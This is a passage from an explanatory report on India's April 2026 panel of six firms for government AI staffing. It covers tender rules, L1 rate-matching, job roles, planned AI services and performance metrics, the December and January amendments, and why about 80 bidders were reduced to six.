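# India's 2026 panel of six firms for government AI work: TCS, Innefu Labs, CoRover, Cactus, Kyndryl and NEC

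## What was decided, and how the Indian government buys technology

In April 2026 India's National e-Governance Division (NeGD), a technology unit of the central government, approved six companies to supply AI staff to public bodies. The six are Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), India's largest IT-services company; Innefu Labs and CoRover, two much smaller Indian AI firms; Cactus, a science-communication and technology company; and the Indian subsidiaries of Kyndryl, an American IT-services company, and NEC, a Japanese technology group. NeGD chose them from about 80 bidders. Central ministries, state governments and state-owned companies can now ask the six for engineers, data scientists and other specialists, and every firm must charge the same monthly price for a given role. The arrangement runs from 23 April 2026 to 23 April 2028, according to NeGD's public register, with a possible third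 year.

India calls this empanelment. A public body admits suppliers to an approved list, the panel, and other public bodies then hire from it without holding their own competition.

### The ministry, the corporation and the division

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) coordinates Digital India, the government's umbrella programme for putting public services online. Digital India Corporation is a not-for-profit company under the ministry. NeGD's *Request for Empanelment (RFE) of Consulting Organisations* (2023), the tender for an earlier panel, describes NeGD as an "autonomous business division" inside that corporation. NeGD issues its own tenders and signs up its own suppliers, but it acts within the corporation and under the ministry. This is why newspapers credit the same decision to different bodies. Some say the ministry chose the six firms, as in Madhyamam's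 *Indian government selects six firms to support AI projects by central ministries*, while others credit NeGD, as in SightsIn Plus' *TCS and 5 Firms Selected to Power Government Digital Services* (2026).

NeGD also runs public services, including DigiLocker, a digital wallet for official documents, and UMANG, a single app for services from many government departments. So it is a customer of its own panel as well as its manager. Its tender, *Empanelment of Partner Agencies for Deployment of AI/ML Resources* (2025), sets out a plan for a "Unified AI Team" that would take on AI problems from NeGD itself and from ministries and departments. The tender lists DigiLocker and UMANG among the intended uses.

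### From tender to order

Without a panel, a ministry that wants five data engineers has to write a tender, advertise it, wait for bids, score them and sign a contract with the winner. The next ministry with the same need has to repeat the process. Under empanelment, one body runs the competition once for everyone. NeGD gave this reason for the AI panel, saying ministries would get specialists "without repetitive tendering cycles".

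NeGD began the process on 18 November 2025 by publishing a Request for Empanelment (RFE), a tender that invites firms to apply for a panel. Bidders uploaded proof of eligibility, a technical proposal and a price for each role. A committee checked eligibility, then scored the technical proposals. Under the rules, it could open a firm's price bid only if the firm had reached the minimum score.

In procurement, L1 means the lowest evaluated price among the qualified bidders, and also the bidder who offered it. The L1 bidder often wins the whole job in an ordinary tender, but on a panel like this one, the L1 price applies to every firm.

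Suppose three firms qualify, and their monthly prices for one person in each role add up to 50 lakh, 55 lakh and 60 lakh rupees. (A lakh is 100,000 and a crore is 10 million.) The first firm is L1, and its price for each role becomes the rate card. The other two can join only if they accept that card in writing, for every role, within five working days of NeGD's notice. Each firm that accepts receives a Letter of Empanelment, which entitles it to compete for orders.

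An order starts with a Resource Deployment Request, in which a public body lists the roles it wants to fill, the number of people, the place and the length of the job. Under the tender's rules, the request goes to all the panel firms at the same time. They put forward candidates, and the public body chooses among them on what NeGD called a "best-fit and first-available basis". NeGD requires every firm to charge the common rate, so at this stage the firms compete on the quality of their candidates and how fast they can find them, not on price.

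The competition for the AI panel took just over five months, from the tender in November to the start of the panel in late April. A ministry that uses the panel skips that step, but it still has to wait for people to arrive. Firms have up to 30 working days to propose candidates, though a different clause of the same tender gives them 15 to 20. Once the public body has made its choice, the firm has another 60 calendar days to put the person in place. NeGD's *Corrigendum/Addendum* (2025), an official amendment to the tender issued in December 2025, lengthened this second limit from 30 working days. If the firms use all the time they have, a ministry waits more than three months, which is still faster than a fresh tender followed by a hiring period.

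NeGD lets public bodies send requests through it or go straight to the firms at the same rates, "without reporting to NeGD", so no single office necessarily knows how much work the panel generates. The news agency ANI reported in *MeitY Empowers 6 Tech Firms, Including TCS & CoRover, for AI Mission* (2026) that ministries could engage the companies directly instead of floating a tender for every AI project.

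It is also unclear how far the panel's rules apply to orders that bypass NeGD. One bidder asked whether the fixed rates would bind the firms when a government body ran its own open tender. NeGD replied that the RFE "governs only NeGD-routed deployments" and that external tenders fall outside it. A ministry may therefore still hold its own competition, and a panel firm may quote a different price there. But limiting the RFE to NeGD-routed deployments is hard to reconcile with the clause that lets ministries hire directly at the panel's rates. NeGD also told bidders that its standard payment schedule applies to projects routed through it, and that other public bodies will make their own arrangements.

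### A place on the list, with no promise of work

NeGD stated in the tender that "Empanelment shall not constitute a guarantee of work." Neither the December corrigendum nor a further one in January, NeGD's *Corrigendum RFE IV* (2026), changed that line. Public bodies hire from the panel if and when they need to, so the award itself had no contract value. Any figure for the panel's worth to the six firms would have to come from the orders that follow.

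One bidder asked for an indication of future demand so that it could plan its hiring. NeGD answered that it would communicate its needs through individual requests, and that whether to issue a forecast was an internal decision.

The change to the performance guarantee supports the same conclusion. A performance guarantee is a bank's undertaking to pay the buyer if the supplier fails to deliver. The original tender required one from each firm within 15 days of its Letter of Empanelment, equal to 5% of its first order or ₹10 lakh (1 million rupees), whichever was higher. This was odd, because a firm might not have an order by then. In the December corrigendum, NeGD dropped this requirement and asked instead for a guarantee of 3% of the value of each request that a firm fills, so a firm now puts money at risk only when it has work.

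Joining the panel costs money, though, because the tender requires firms to keep a bench of qualified people available for deployment or as replacements, even when no work comes in. When a bidder asked if it could decline requests for lack of capacity, NeGD replied that it expected firms to maintain enough people and that only those that responded in time would be considered. This is presumably less of a burden for TCS, which has an enormous workforce, than for a company of CoRover's size.

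NeGD also told a bidder that the tender had no cap on the number of firms, and that all those meeting the qualification and price conditions could join. The panel ended up with six. In the January corrigendum, NeGD added clause 7.3.A, which allows it to reopen the panel during its term. New firms must pass the same evaluation and accept the existing L1 rates without negotiation, and they join only for the rest of the term.

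### NeGD's other panels

None of this machinery was new in 2026. The register that NeGD publishes has ten entries, and AI staff is one of them:

| Service | Start | End | Number of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface designers and front-end developers | 6 May 2026 | 6 May 2027 | 2 |
| AI staff | 23 April 2026 | 23 April 2028 | left blank |
| On-premises security audits | 7 April 2026 | 7 April 2028 | 5 |
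| Call centres | 12 February 2026 | 11 February 2029 | 10 |
| Messaging software | 5 January 2026 | 5 January 2029 | 5 |
| Event management | 9 September 2024 | 9 September 2026 | 8 for small events, 9 for large |
| Merchandise and printing | 9 September 2024 | 9 September 2026 | left blank |
| Consulting | 17 May 2024 | 17 May 2027 | 7 |
| Surveys | 22 June 2023 | 21 June 2026 | 4 |
| Translation | 8 November 2021 | 8 November 2024 | 4 |

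NeGD drew two of these lists from existing panels. It took its interface designers from firms that Digital India Corporation had already empanelled, and its security auditors from firms on the panel of CERT-In, the national cybersecurity agency.

The consulting panel is the most similar to the AI panel. NeGD issued the tender on 21 December 2023 and the panel began in May 2024, so that competition also took about five months. Ministries, state departments and state-owned companies could all use it, paying for consultants' time at agreed rates. Its scope included artificial intelligence and machine learning, which the tender listed as emerging technologies alongside blockchain, drones, quantum technology and the metaverse. A ministry that wanted advice on AI in 2025 could therefore already get it through this panel. The 2026 panel added twelve specific roles, from data engineer to AI architect,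 with a price for each.

The paperwork appears to have become quite standardised. Every bidder for the AI panel had to sign an integrity pact, a pledge against bribery and collusion, and the version in the original tender called the exercise the "Empanelment of Law Firms". When a bidder asked for a corrected text, NeGD answered that the template was standard across its staff-hiring panels, although it had printed a corrected preamble earlier in the same document.

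Other government buyers work this way too. NICSI, a state-owned company that buys IT for public bodies, was setting up a panel of security auditors in the same month. NICSI (2026) notified AAA Technologies, a Mumbai firm, of its selection in a letter of 10 April 2026, citing the firm's bid and its "acceptance to match the L1 rates".

### The IndiaAI Mission is a separate programme

The panel is different from the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main programme for developing the country's AI industry. The Mission pays for computing power and helps fund Indian models. By August 2026 the government had picked 20 proposals for Indian foundation models (large general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular tasks) and approved 237 projects for subsidised computing, ANI reported in *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The computing came to 93.18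 lakh GPU hours, or about 9.3 million hours on the specialised chips used to train and run AI models.

The firms on NeGD's panel supply staff. They do not receive grants to build models, and NeGD told bidders that it would provide all the computing power. The panel is not tied to Indian models. NeGD named Llama, which is American, and Mistral, which is French, as examples of open models that the staff might run.

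The two programmes are easy to confuse. MeitY is behind both, and the IndiaAI Mission has its own panel of 15 companies that supply computing power. The Mission has also produced 20 working applications, by ANI's count, so the programmes overlap in subject even though they buy different things. Press coverage has added to the confusion. The headline of ANI's July report said the six firms were joining an "AI Mission", while the text called it a "Government AI Mission" and said the work aligned with both Digital India and the IndiaAI Mission. The tender's title places the panel under Digital India.

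## November 2025: the AI staff and services the government asked for

NeGD wanted the panel, first, to staff its own Unified AI Team, which would design, build and run AI software for ministries and departments. It described the team as "a central technical resource hub for government AI initiatives". A ministry with a backlog of scanned applications, for example, could ask the team for help instead of first hiring its own engineers.

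The panel firms would supply the staff. These workers would be on contract, in a government office or remote, under a project lead chosen by NeGD or the ministry.

NeGD expected these people to work in seven areas. Five were documents and images, chatbots and voice assistants, large language models (AI models trained on huge amounts of text), the underlying data systems, and setting up a shared server for AI models. NeGD gave much less detail on the other two, which were predictive analytics for government dashboards and checks that AI systems follow policy and can explain their results.

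### The twelve roles

A service that reads scanned forms would need most of the twelve roles. The business analyst writes down what the ministry wants. Data engineers gather the scans and build the systems that store and move them, and data scientists prepare the scans and test models on them. AI and machine learning (AI/ML) engineers train the model and connect it to other software. Machine learning operations (MLOps) engineers put the model into service, watch for failures and keep it running. A quality assurance (QA) engineer tests the result. Four of these jobs also have a lead role for more experienced people, and an architect and a programme manager oversee the project.

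| Work | Role | Years of experience, November 2025 | Years of experience, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and management | AI / solution architect | 10+, with 5 in AI system design | unchanged |
| | Programme manager | 10+, with 3 in AI programmes | unchanged |
| | Business analyst | 5–8 | 5+ |
| Data | Data science lead | 8–10 | 8+ |
| | Data engineering lead | 8–10 | 8+ |
| | Data scientist | 3–6 | 4+ |
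| | Data engineer | 3–6 | 3+ |
| Models | AI/ML lead | 7–9 | 7+ |
| | AI/ML engineer | 3–6 | 4+ |
| Operation | MLOps lead | 7–9 | 6+ |
| | MLOps engineer | 3–6 | 3+ |
| Testing | AI QA engineer | 4–7 | 4+ |

The experience ranges in the November tender left it unclear whether a firm could offer someone with nine years for a post marked 3–6 years. In December NeGD replaced the ranges with minimums and told a bidder that firms could propose people with more experience. The price for a role doesn't depend on the candidate's experience, so a firm gains from proposing a senior candidate only if that person wins it the order. NeGD also changed three of the minimums. The new numbers match those already in the tender's price form, which had differed from the tender's table of roles.

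The requirements for the programme manager are inconsistent. In the same corrigendum, NeGD rewrote the job description under the title of product manager, and asked for 8 to 12 years in product management and a record of AI products with more than 100,000 users. This person would set the roadmap and look after 8 to 10 AI initiatives at once. But the table of roles still lists a programme manager with at least 10 years' experience. NeGD added a note that the table's figures also apply to the job descriptions, so the minimum is presumably 10 years.

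One bidder wanted a cybersecurity expert added to the list of twelve roles, because the staff would be running AI systems on government infrastructure under strict security rules. NeGD declined. It also excluded front-end work, the screens that people see and use, although a ministry can set interface requirements in its own request. A public body can ask for specialists beyond the twelve roles if NeGD approves.

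### A shared server for AI models

The first item on NeGD's list of work was an inference server, a set of computers that runs trained AI models and answers requests from other software. No such server existed when the firms were bidding.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot in the UMANG app how to renew a driving licence. UMANG sends the question to the server through an API, a fixed format for requests between programs. The server runs the question through a language model and returns an answer. It might then use the same model to summarise a circular for another department. The projects share the machines, so they do not each have to buy their own. NeGD can also replace the model without anyone rewriting UMANG.

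NeGD wanted the server hosted on approved government infrastructure, such as MeghRaj, the government's cloud service, or the National Informatics Centre, its IT agency. Panel staff would first test open models, which anyone can download and run, on the intended uses and work out how much computing power each model needs. They would then write the specification, install the models, and run load and security tests. New versions would go first to a small share of users, so staff could withdraw a bad one quickly. Staff would also write the rules on which projects may use the server, and would keep experiments separate from live services.

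The server must also be able to switch to paid models, and NeGD named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon's AWS and Microsoft's Azure as possible suppliers. Its reasons for running open models itself were security, compliance and "adherence to data localization norms" (rules on keeping data in the country). With a paid model, the text of a request normally leaves the government's machines for the supplier's. A common interface lets a project use a paid model where that is acceptable and an open one otherwise.

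Bidders asked who would pay for the commercial models. In two answers NeGD said that it or the ministry concerned would be responsible for licence fees and access, but in a third it left the cost of commercial models to be settled for each order. For other paid tools, the staff need NeGD's approval and a written justification, and NeGD then pays. When a bidder asked for a list of permitted open models, NeGD replied, "Not feasible right now." Another asked about the server's hardware, models and expected traffic, and NeGD left all of that to later requests, so firms knew fairly well what the server was for but not how big it would be.

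### The six services

NeGD listed six services that the staff might build, each as a separate module that different departments could reuse. It later told bidders that the six were examples. An order need not include any of them, and a ministry can ask for something else.

The summary service condenses circulars, scheme documents and notices for citizens and call-centre staff, and sorts them by type. NeGD also mentioned cabinet notes, where a mistake would be more serious. Chatbots would answer questions in English and regional languages. The software would search annual reports, FAQs and other government files for relevant passages, and the model would write its answer from them.

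Voice form-filling is for people who prefer speaking to typing, and for field workers who collect information from others. The software turns speech into text, then must match the words to fields such as name, village and date of birth. The same service would also take spoken commands to navigate a government website.

Another service uses optical character recognition (OCR) to read scanned certificates, identity documents and handwritten forms, then extracts and checks the details. The face-matching service compares a person's face with a stored photo, for example to record attendance or confirm identity online. A liveness check then looks for signs that a real person is at the camera, rather than a printed photo or a video.

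These services depend on Indian data, particularly for the regional languages. NeGD said it would supply speech recordings in several languages, scanned forms, handwriting samples and templates of identity documents. The panel staff would have to clean and label this data.

### How a DigiLocker agent would work

The sixth and most ambitious service is AI agents, software in which a model plans the steps of a task and calls other systems to carry them out. NeGD chose the DigiLocker document wallet as the starting point and asked for a working example in which an agent fetches and verifies a document.

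Take a student who applies for a scholarship through a private education app. NeGD wants outside developers to be able to build its agents into their own products, so the app could contain the DigiLocker agent. The student asks it to add a school marksheet to the application. Under the features that NeGD listed, the task might run like this:

1. The agent works out which document the student wants and what it is for.
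2. It plans the steps: confirm the student's permission, find the marksheet, check it and attach it.
3. It sends a request to DigiLocker through an approved API and receives the marksheet.
4. It checks that the marksheet comes from the right exam board and that the name matches the application.
5. Submitting the application is hard to undo, so the agent stops until a person approves.
6. Throughout, it records its decisions and requests in a log for auditors.

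If the two names differ, perhaps because the exam board used another spelling, the agent should pass the case to a human operator instead of guessing.

Ordinary software can handle the third step. The model interprets the request, plans the task and deals with surprises such as the misspelt name. An agent that misinterprets what the student wants could fetch the wrong document through a valid request to DigiLocker.

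NeGD has not yet settled how much an agent may do alone. One bidder asked whether "agent" meant a program that carries out tightly controlled tasks or a system that plans and acts over many steps. NeGD replied that each request would set the degree of autonomy. It gave a similar answer when asked if one agent could work across both UMANG and DigiLocker. It promised a test version of DigiLocker, with test credentials, so developers should not have to use citizens' real documents.

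### The performance figures

In the November tender, NeGD attached performance figures to each service:

| Service | Figures |
|---|---|
| Document summaries | ROUGE at least 0.45; BERTScore at least 0.85; factual accuracy at least 90% |
| Chatbots | Intent F1 at least 0.90; entity F1 at least 0.88; reply within 1.5 seconds; BLEU above 25 |
| Voice form-filling | Word error rate at most 6%; character error rate at most 2%; slot F1 at least 0.90; noise robustness at least 80% |
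| Scanned forms | 95% of characters and 90% of words correct; field F1 at least 0.90; layout accuracy at least 0.85 |
| Face matching | False acceptance at most 0.5%; response within 300 milliseconds |
| AI agents | Task completion at least 85%; decision F1 and intent F1 at least 0.90; error recovery at least 80% |

NeGD called these figures illustrative. It wrote them to score bidders on systems they had already built, which counted for 10 of the 100 marks, not to set targets for the services ministries would later order.

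**Word error rate** is the number of words that transcription software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. If a farmer dictates 50 words and the software makes three mistakes, the rate is 3/50, or 6%, which just passes, and a fourth mistake would raise it to 8%.

Every word counts equally, though, so a mistake in "please" raises the error rate as much as a mistake in a bank account number, which can send a payment to the wrong person. An average can also hide poor performance in one language. If nine-tenths of the words are in Hindi, with an error rate of 4%, and the rest are in a language with a rate of 20%, the overall rate is 5.6%. The system passes, even though it gets one word in five wrong in the second language.

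Slot F1 deals with part of this problem because it scores the boxes on the form instead of the words. It combines the share of the software's answers that are right with the share of the correct answers that the software found. If a form has ten boxes and the software fills nine, eight of them correctly, the two shares are 8/9 and 8/10. The F1 score is then about 0.84, below the 0.90 that NeGD wanted.

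One measure is rarely enough. With 95% of characters on scanned forms correct, and errors spread at random, the software would read a 12-digit identity number without a mistake only about 54% of the time (0.95^12). For summaries, ROUGE measures how many words the software's version shares with one that a person wrote. If the human version is "Farmers with under two hectares can apply until 31 March" and the software writes "cannot" for "can", nine words out of ten still match. The summary scores 0.9, twice the required level, even though its meaning is reversed. NeGD's separate figure for factual accuracy covers this, but at 90% it still allows a fair number of errors.

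**False acceptance** is the share of impostor attempts that a face-matching system lets through. At 0.5%, five of every 1,000 impostor attempts would succeed. The measure leaves out genuine users who are turned away, so a system that rejected everybody would have a perfect score. NeGD set no figure for false rejections. It also set no separate figure for the liveness check, so a bidder could meet the 0.5% limit in tests where impostors showed their own faces and nobody tried a photo or video. An attendance system that compares each face with 1,000 stored photos would produce about five wrong matches per person at an error rate of 0.5% per comparison.

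**Task completion** of 85% means that a DigiLocker agent may fail 150 requests in every 1,000. Meeting this threshold is harder than it may look, because errors build up over a task. An agent that gets each of five steps right 97% of the time, with independent errors, finishes about 86% of its tasks. At 90% a step, it would finish only about 59%. The completion rate counts an agent that stops and asks for help as a failure, just like one that sends a stranger's marksheet to a scholarship office. The error recovery figure measures how often an agent gets back on track after a mistake, but not the harm done when it doesn't.

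In December, before the bid deadline, NeGD deleted the 10-mark clause and its thresholds. Bidders could instead earn 5 marks for showing benchmark results in their presentations, and NeGD accepted logs, recorded demonstrations and internal test summaries as evidence. This makes the results hard to compare, since a 6% error rate is much easier to reach on clear studio speech than on a phone call from a busy market. NeGD promised government datasets for "uniform benchmarking", but in another answer it left them to later requests, so the firms probably chose their own test data.

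NeGD left accuracy targets for the services to be set in each request. It gave this answer to a bidder who asked about a limit on hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes produce. When another bidder asked what false acceptance and false rejection rates to expect from face matching, NeGD replied that the tender prescribed none, which was true only because it had just removed the 0.5% limit. If a ministry leaves targets out of its request, it can't fall back on the November figures.

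### Staff supply or whole projects

Several bidders were unsure whether the government was hiring people or buying finished systems. When a firm only supplies staff, the ministry directs the work and bears most of the risk of failure, whereas a firm with a project contract promises a working system and must fix it if it falls short.

The November tender was unclear about whether firms would only supply staff or also deliver projects themselves. Its title and prices concerned staff, but NeGD included "end-to-end AI project execution" in the scope and wrote of several services that "the selected agency shall design and implement" them. When a bidder queried this wording, NeGD replied in December that it meant the staff the firm supplies, "not the agency as a separate delivery entity". Another bidder proposed that the panel also take on project-based work, with a defined scope and shared management.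 NeGD rejected this, saying the scope was "Resource deployment-based".

The firms quote monthly prices for staff, never a price for a system, but on orders that go through NeGD, 40% of the payment depends on deliverables such as agreed outputs and documentation. The November tender already included this term. Bidders objected that they would not control how the government used their staff, and that people from several firms might work on the same project, but NeGD kept the 40%. A firm can therefore lose money over a result when someone else was directing the work.

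The December amendments clarified the staff model without widening it. In January 2026 NeGD changed the rules on liability, very low bids and the reopening of the panel, but still described the firms as "providing skilled resources on a secondment basis". A later NeGD notification uses the broader phrase "AI-Driven Project Delivery". That phrase is compatible with staff supply, since seconded engineers also deliver projects, and the wording of a notification does not by itself amend a tender. A ministry that wants one firm to answer for a complete system would need terms beyond those in the December and January amendments.

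## November 2025 to April 2026: how about 80 bidders were reduced to six

NeGD's *Request for Empanelment* (2025), the original version of the tender, sets out four stages of selection: an eligibility check, a technical score out of 100 from a committee of officials and experts, the opening of price bids, and acceptance of the lowest bidder's rates.

So a bidder could miss out by failing an entry condition, scoring too low, or turning down the rates. More than 80 companies bid, according to Telecomlive's *TCS, Kyndryl, NEC & two other firms empanelled to build, run AI*, and six reached the panel. By the time they bid, NeGD had revised the November rules over two months, making the competition easier to enter but harder to pass.

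### Easier to enter

Bidders sent in more than 250 questions and requests, many of them about who could take part. NeGD answered in December and at the same time relaxed four of the eight entry conditions, those on turnover, net worth, staff numbers and AI experience:

| Condition | November 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly turnover over three years | ₹50 crore | ₹25 crore |
| Net worth | Positive for three years in a row | No condition |
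| Full-time employees | 200 | 100 |
| Small firms and startups | NeGD may exempt them from the turnover and staff tests | Exempt from both |
| Qualifying AI project | At least ₹3 crore, in India | At least ₹1 crore, in India or abroad |
| Proof of staff numbers | Provident fund or state insurance records, with an accountant's certificate | The firm's own signed declaration |

"Small firms" here means companies on the government's register of micro, small and medium enterprises. In a note to the same corrigendum, NeGD still expected those seeking the exemption to show equivalent experience with AI projects, or research in the form of products or patents.

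The qualifying project had to be for a government body, a state-owned company or a listed company. A firm without one could instead present a model that had matched leading ones such as GPT or LLaMA in a public or client test, or prove that it had trained or fine-tuned large models itself. A biometrics company asked whether test results from NIST, the American standards agency, would be enough. NeGD replied that it accepted published benchmark reports and independent audits.

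The other four conditions did not change. Bidders had to be companies or limited liability partnerships registered in India, which is presumably why Kyndryl and NEC took part through Indian subsidiaries. They needed three years in operation, valid tax registration and a clean record with government buyers. They also needed one of three credentials: ISO 27001 for information security, CMMI level 3 for software development, or partner status with the cloud business of Amazon, Microsoft or Google. F9 Cybrisk Tech, a startup founded in September 2024, asked for an exemption from the three-year rule. NeGD referred it to the corrigendum, which contains no such exemption.

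Some bidders asked for stricter rules that would have favoured large firms. One request was for a minimum of 1,000 employees, at least 100 of them AI or data specialists. Others were to make all three credentials compulsory and to split the panel into two tiers by size and experience. NeGD instead halved the staff minimum, still required only one credential, and kept a single list.

NeGD also turned down several requests that would have helped smaller firms. They could not bid jointly or add small projects together to reach ₹1 crore. Every bidder had to submit profiles for all 12 roles, even if it wanted to supply only, say, speech engineers. When a bidder asked for startups to be exempt from the tests of past work, NeGD replied, "No exemption for startups is being given from technical criterion." Startups could enter more easily than before, but the committee would score them on the same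 scale as TCS.

### Harder to pass

NeGD changed that scale in the December corrigendum too. It removed two of the original six headings, moved their 15 marks to other parts of the score and raised the pass mark:

| What the committee scored | Marks, November | Marks, December | How a firm earned them in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past AI projects | 25 | 30 | 10 for one project, then 5 for each further project, up to five projects |
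| Staff | 15 | 15 | 6 for CVs, 6 for interviews with sample candidates, 3 for a note on hiring, training and replacements |
| Written proposal | 20 | 20 | 5 each for grasp of NeGD's aims, design of the services, integration plan and AI safeguards |
| Presentation | 25 | 35 | 20–30 minutes, followed by questions |
| Benchmark results | 10 | – | Now part of the presentation |
| Specialist staff profiles | 5 | – | Now part of the presentation |
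| **Pass mark** | **70** | **75** | |

For the staff score, NeGD had first asked for three CVs for each of the 12 roles, or 36 in all. A startup pointed out that its whole AI team had five members. NeGD cut the number to two per role, or 24 in all, and called the CVs "indicative", meaning that a firm was not promising to supply those particular people. It also added interviews, in which the committee would question some of the people a firm put forward and mark them on technical depth and problem-solving.

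In the new table, NeGD gave the presentation 35 marks, but the marks for its six parts add up to 40. NeGD also contradicted itself on how many service areas a bidder had to cover. It gave 10 marks in the presentation for explaining the design of "all 6 AI Service Areas", from document summaries to AI agents, and asked for a design of each in the written proposal. But in the same document it told bidders that they did not have to cover all six and could concentrate on the services they knew best. A chatbot company that followed this advice might have lost marks to a firm that covered everything.

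One bidder asked NeGD to drop the written proposal and the presentation, arguing that no project existed yet and that removing them would avoid "subjective interpretation". NeGD refused because it wanted to see whether firms could design services for use across the country. The proposal and presentation were worth 55 marks. Only the 30 marks for past projects followed a formula, so most of the score depended on the committee's judgement.

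The formula mattered a great deal, though, because of the higher pass mark. Take a firm with two accepted projects. Under the November rules it would have earned 15 marks for them and needed 55 of the other 75, or 73%. From December it still earned 15, but needed 60 of the other 70, or 86%. The same sum for other firms gives these shares:

| Accepted projects | Share of the other marks needed, November | Share of the other marks needed, December |
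|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | Cannot pass |
| 1 | 80% | 93% |
| 2 | 73% | 86% |
| 3 | 73% | 79% |
| 4 | 60% | 71% |
| 5 or more | 60% | 64% |

The increase was steepest for firms with one or two projects, which would include many startups. A firm with five hardly noticed it.

A firm that had no project worth ₹1 crore got zero for this part of the score, however many smaller ones it had done. It could reach 70 marks at most, five short of a pass. (If the committee marked the presentation out of 40, it could reach exactly 75 with a perfect score everywhere else.) The flexible entry conditions let a company bid on the basis of an excellent model and no large contract, but the scoring left it practically no chance of passing.

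On the other hand, the lower project value helped firms whose largest contract was worth between ₹1 crore and ₹3 crore. NeGD nearly reversed this change. The corrigendum it posted on 16 January 2026 required one project of ₹3 crore in one column of the scoring table and ₹1 crore in the next. NeGD's *Corrigendum 6 RFE* (2026), dated 19 January, set the value at ₹1 crore in both columns, eight days before bids were due.

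The January amendments also changed how a firm could prove its experience. AI work for banks or security agencies often comes with a non-disclosure agreement, and several bidders said they couldn't show NeGD their contracts. In December NeGD had ruled out anonymous claims that it could not check. On 16 January it agreed to accept a statement certified by the client, but the statement had to name the client, which a confidentiality agreement may well forbid. Three days later NeGD allowed bidders to hide the client's name in contracts and work orders. Bidders had to supply at least two of three kinds of evidence: a client certificate, a work order or contract extract, and financial records certified by an accountant. NeGD tightened the rules for unfinished projects, asking for payment receipts as well as proof that the work was half done.

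### Five postponements

NeGD first planned to close the bidding on 15 December 2025 and name the panel on 9 January 2026. It postponed the deadline five times:

| When NeGD announced it | Deadline for bids |
|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 (the tender) | 15 December 2025 |
| 21 November | 24 December |
| 18 December | 7 January 2026 |
| 24 December or later | 16 January |
| 16 January 2026 | 23 January |
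| 19 January | 27 January, 11:59 am |

The first extension came three days after the tender. The December extension was hard to avoid, because NeGD did not post its long list of answers until 18 December, six days before bids were due. But NeGD posted the next set of changes on 16 January, the day bids were then due. A firm that had its bid ready on time then had to check it against new rules on liability, very low prices and proof of experience, and repackage it in four parts instead of two. One part was for the tender fee, and since there was no fee, NeGD asked each bidder to upload a signed statement saying so.

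The paperwork seems to have become confusing by 19 January, when NeGD published a corrigendum that mentioned "the multiple corrigenda issued" and listed all 18 annexes to the tender, with a note on where each belonged. Thirteen of them went into the file for the eligibility check.

The committee was due to open those files at 4 pm on 27 January, four hours after the deadline. The shortlist followed on 27 February. NeGD's original timetable set aside two days for presentations. At half an hour each, 80 firms would have needed about 40 hours, so NeGD evidently expected fewer bidders or expected many to fail the eligibility check. In later timetables, it left the dates of the presentations and the price opening to be announced on its website.

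Press reports named the six firms on 10 April. Telecomlive wrote that the request for empanelment had "closed last week". Bidding had ended in January, so this may refer to the end of the selection as a whole. NeGD issued its formal notification on 23 April, and the two-year term in its register runs from that date.

In June and July, a second round of articles, including a July report by ANI, presented the choice as a new decision. Communications Today's *TCS, NEC among firms selected for govt AI projects* reported that the ministry "has shortlisted six companies". The six names are the same as in April, and NeGD's register has a single entry for the panel, so there was no second selection. Free Press Journal's *Five firms shortlisted for govt AI procurement platform*, which covers a later tender, correctly dates the panel to "earlier this year".

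### The firms that missed out

Telecomlive named seven of the losing bidders. Four are Deloitte, PwC, EY and KPMG, the world's largest accounting and consulting networks. The other three are Fractal Analytics, an Indian AI and data company; Gnani AI, which makes voice software for Indian languages; and Jio Haptik, a chatbot company in the Reliance group. The names of the other losing bidders, at least 68 of them, are not public.

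The stage at which each of the seven was eliminated is also not public. Size is very unlikely to have ruled out Deloitte or KPMG, with or without the December changes. They could have failed the eligibility check over a missing document, since NeGD had warned that it might disqualify incomplete or conditional bids, or they could have scored below 75.

Or the seven may have qualified and refused the rates. Innefu Labs, a much smaller company, set the lowest price, and a consultancy that normally charges more might have preferred to stay out. This is possible only if NeGD drew up the shortlist of 27 February after it opened the prices. If it drew up the list earlier, all seven failed on eligibility or on their technical score. Since some may have turned down the rates, the list of losers can't be read as a ranking of quality.

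There is no obvious pattern in who lost. Gnani AI and Jio Haptik specialise in speech and chatbots, so the marks for covering all six services could have put them at a disadvantage. But CoRover, which is also known for conversational AI, was selected. Some large firms lost to smaller ones, so the scoring cannot simply have favoured size.

### Why so few?

Fewer than one bidder in 13 reached the panel. That looks odd because NeGD had lowered the entry conditions in December, and especially because it had promised in the tender that the panel "shall include all technically qualified bidders who agree to match the L1 manpower rates". If NeGD kept this promise, the other bidders, more than 70 of them, failed the eligibility check, scored too low or declined to match those rates.

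This is quite possible. Lower entry conditions bring in more bidders without raising anyone's marks, and there was no fee to bid. Some of the 80 were probably small companies that the November rules would have excluded and that had little chance of reaching 75 marks. NeGD eased the entry conditions and raised the pass mark in the same document, so a low success rate is to be expected. Six is also a normal size for a panel in NeGD's register.

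The tender leaves some doubt about whether every bidder that passed had to be empanelled. In its table of stages, NeGD described the last one as the "Empanelment of top-ranked bidders", based on their technical scores and their acceptance of the rates. A committee that followed this wording could have taken the best six and left out others that had passed. When NeGD confirmed in December that the panel had no cap, it wrote that all those who met the criteria "may be empanelled", which is weaker than "shall". No public evidence suggests that the committee used a ranking this way, and NeGD's plain promise in the tender counts against it.

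The technical score is the most likely reason for most of the failures. A bidder with three accepted projects needed almost four-fifths of the remaining marks, and the committee could award most of those at its discretion. This is an inference from the rules, and confirming it would require the number of firms left after each stage, which NeGD has not published. Some bidders probably have part of this information, because NeGD planned to open the prices at a meeting in its office, with a video link.

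## The six firms and their earlier work for government

Each of the six firms almost certainly showed the evaluation committee at least one qualifying AI project, because a bidder without one could hardly have reached the pass mark. The public record of their earlier work is less complete. TCS has run some of the Indian government's largest computer systems, while much of the information about Innefu Labs, CoRover and Cactus comes from their own announcements.

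### TCS and Kyndryl: running large systems

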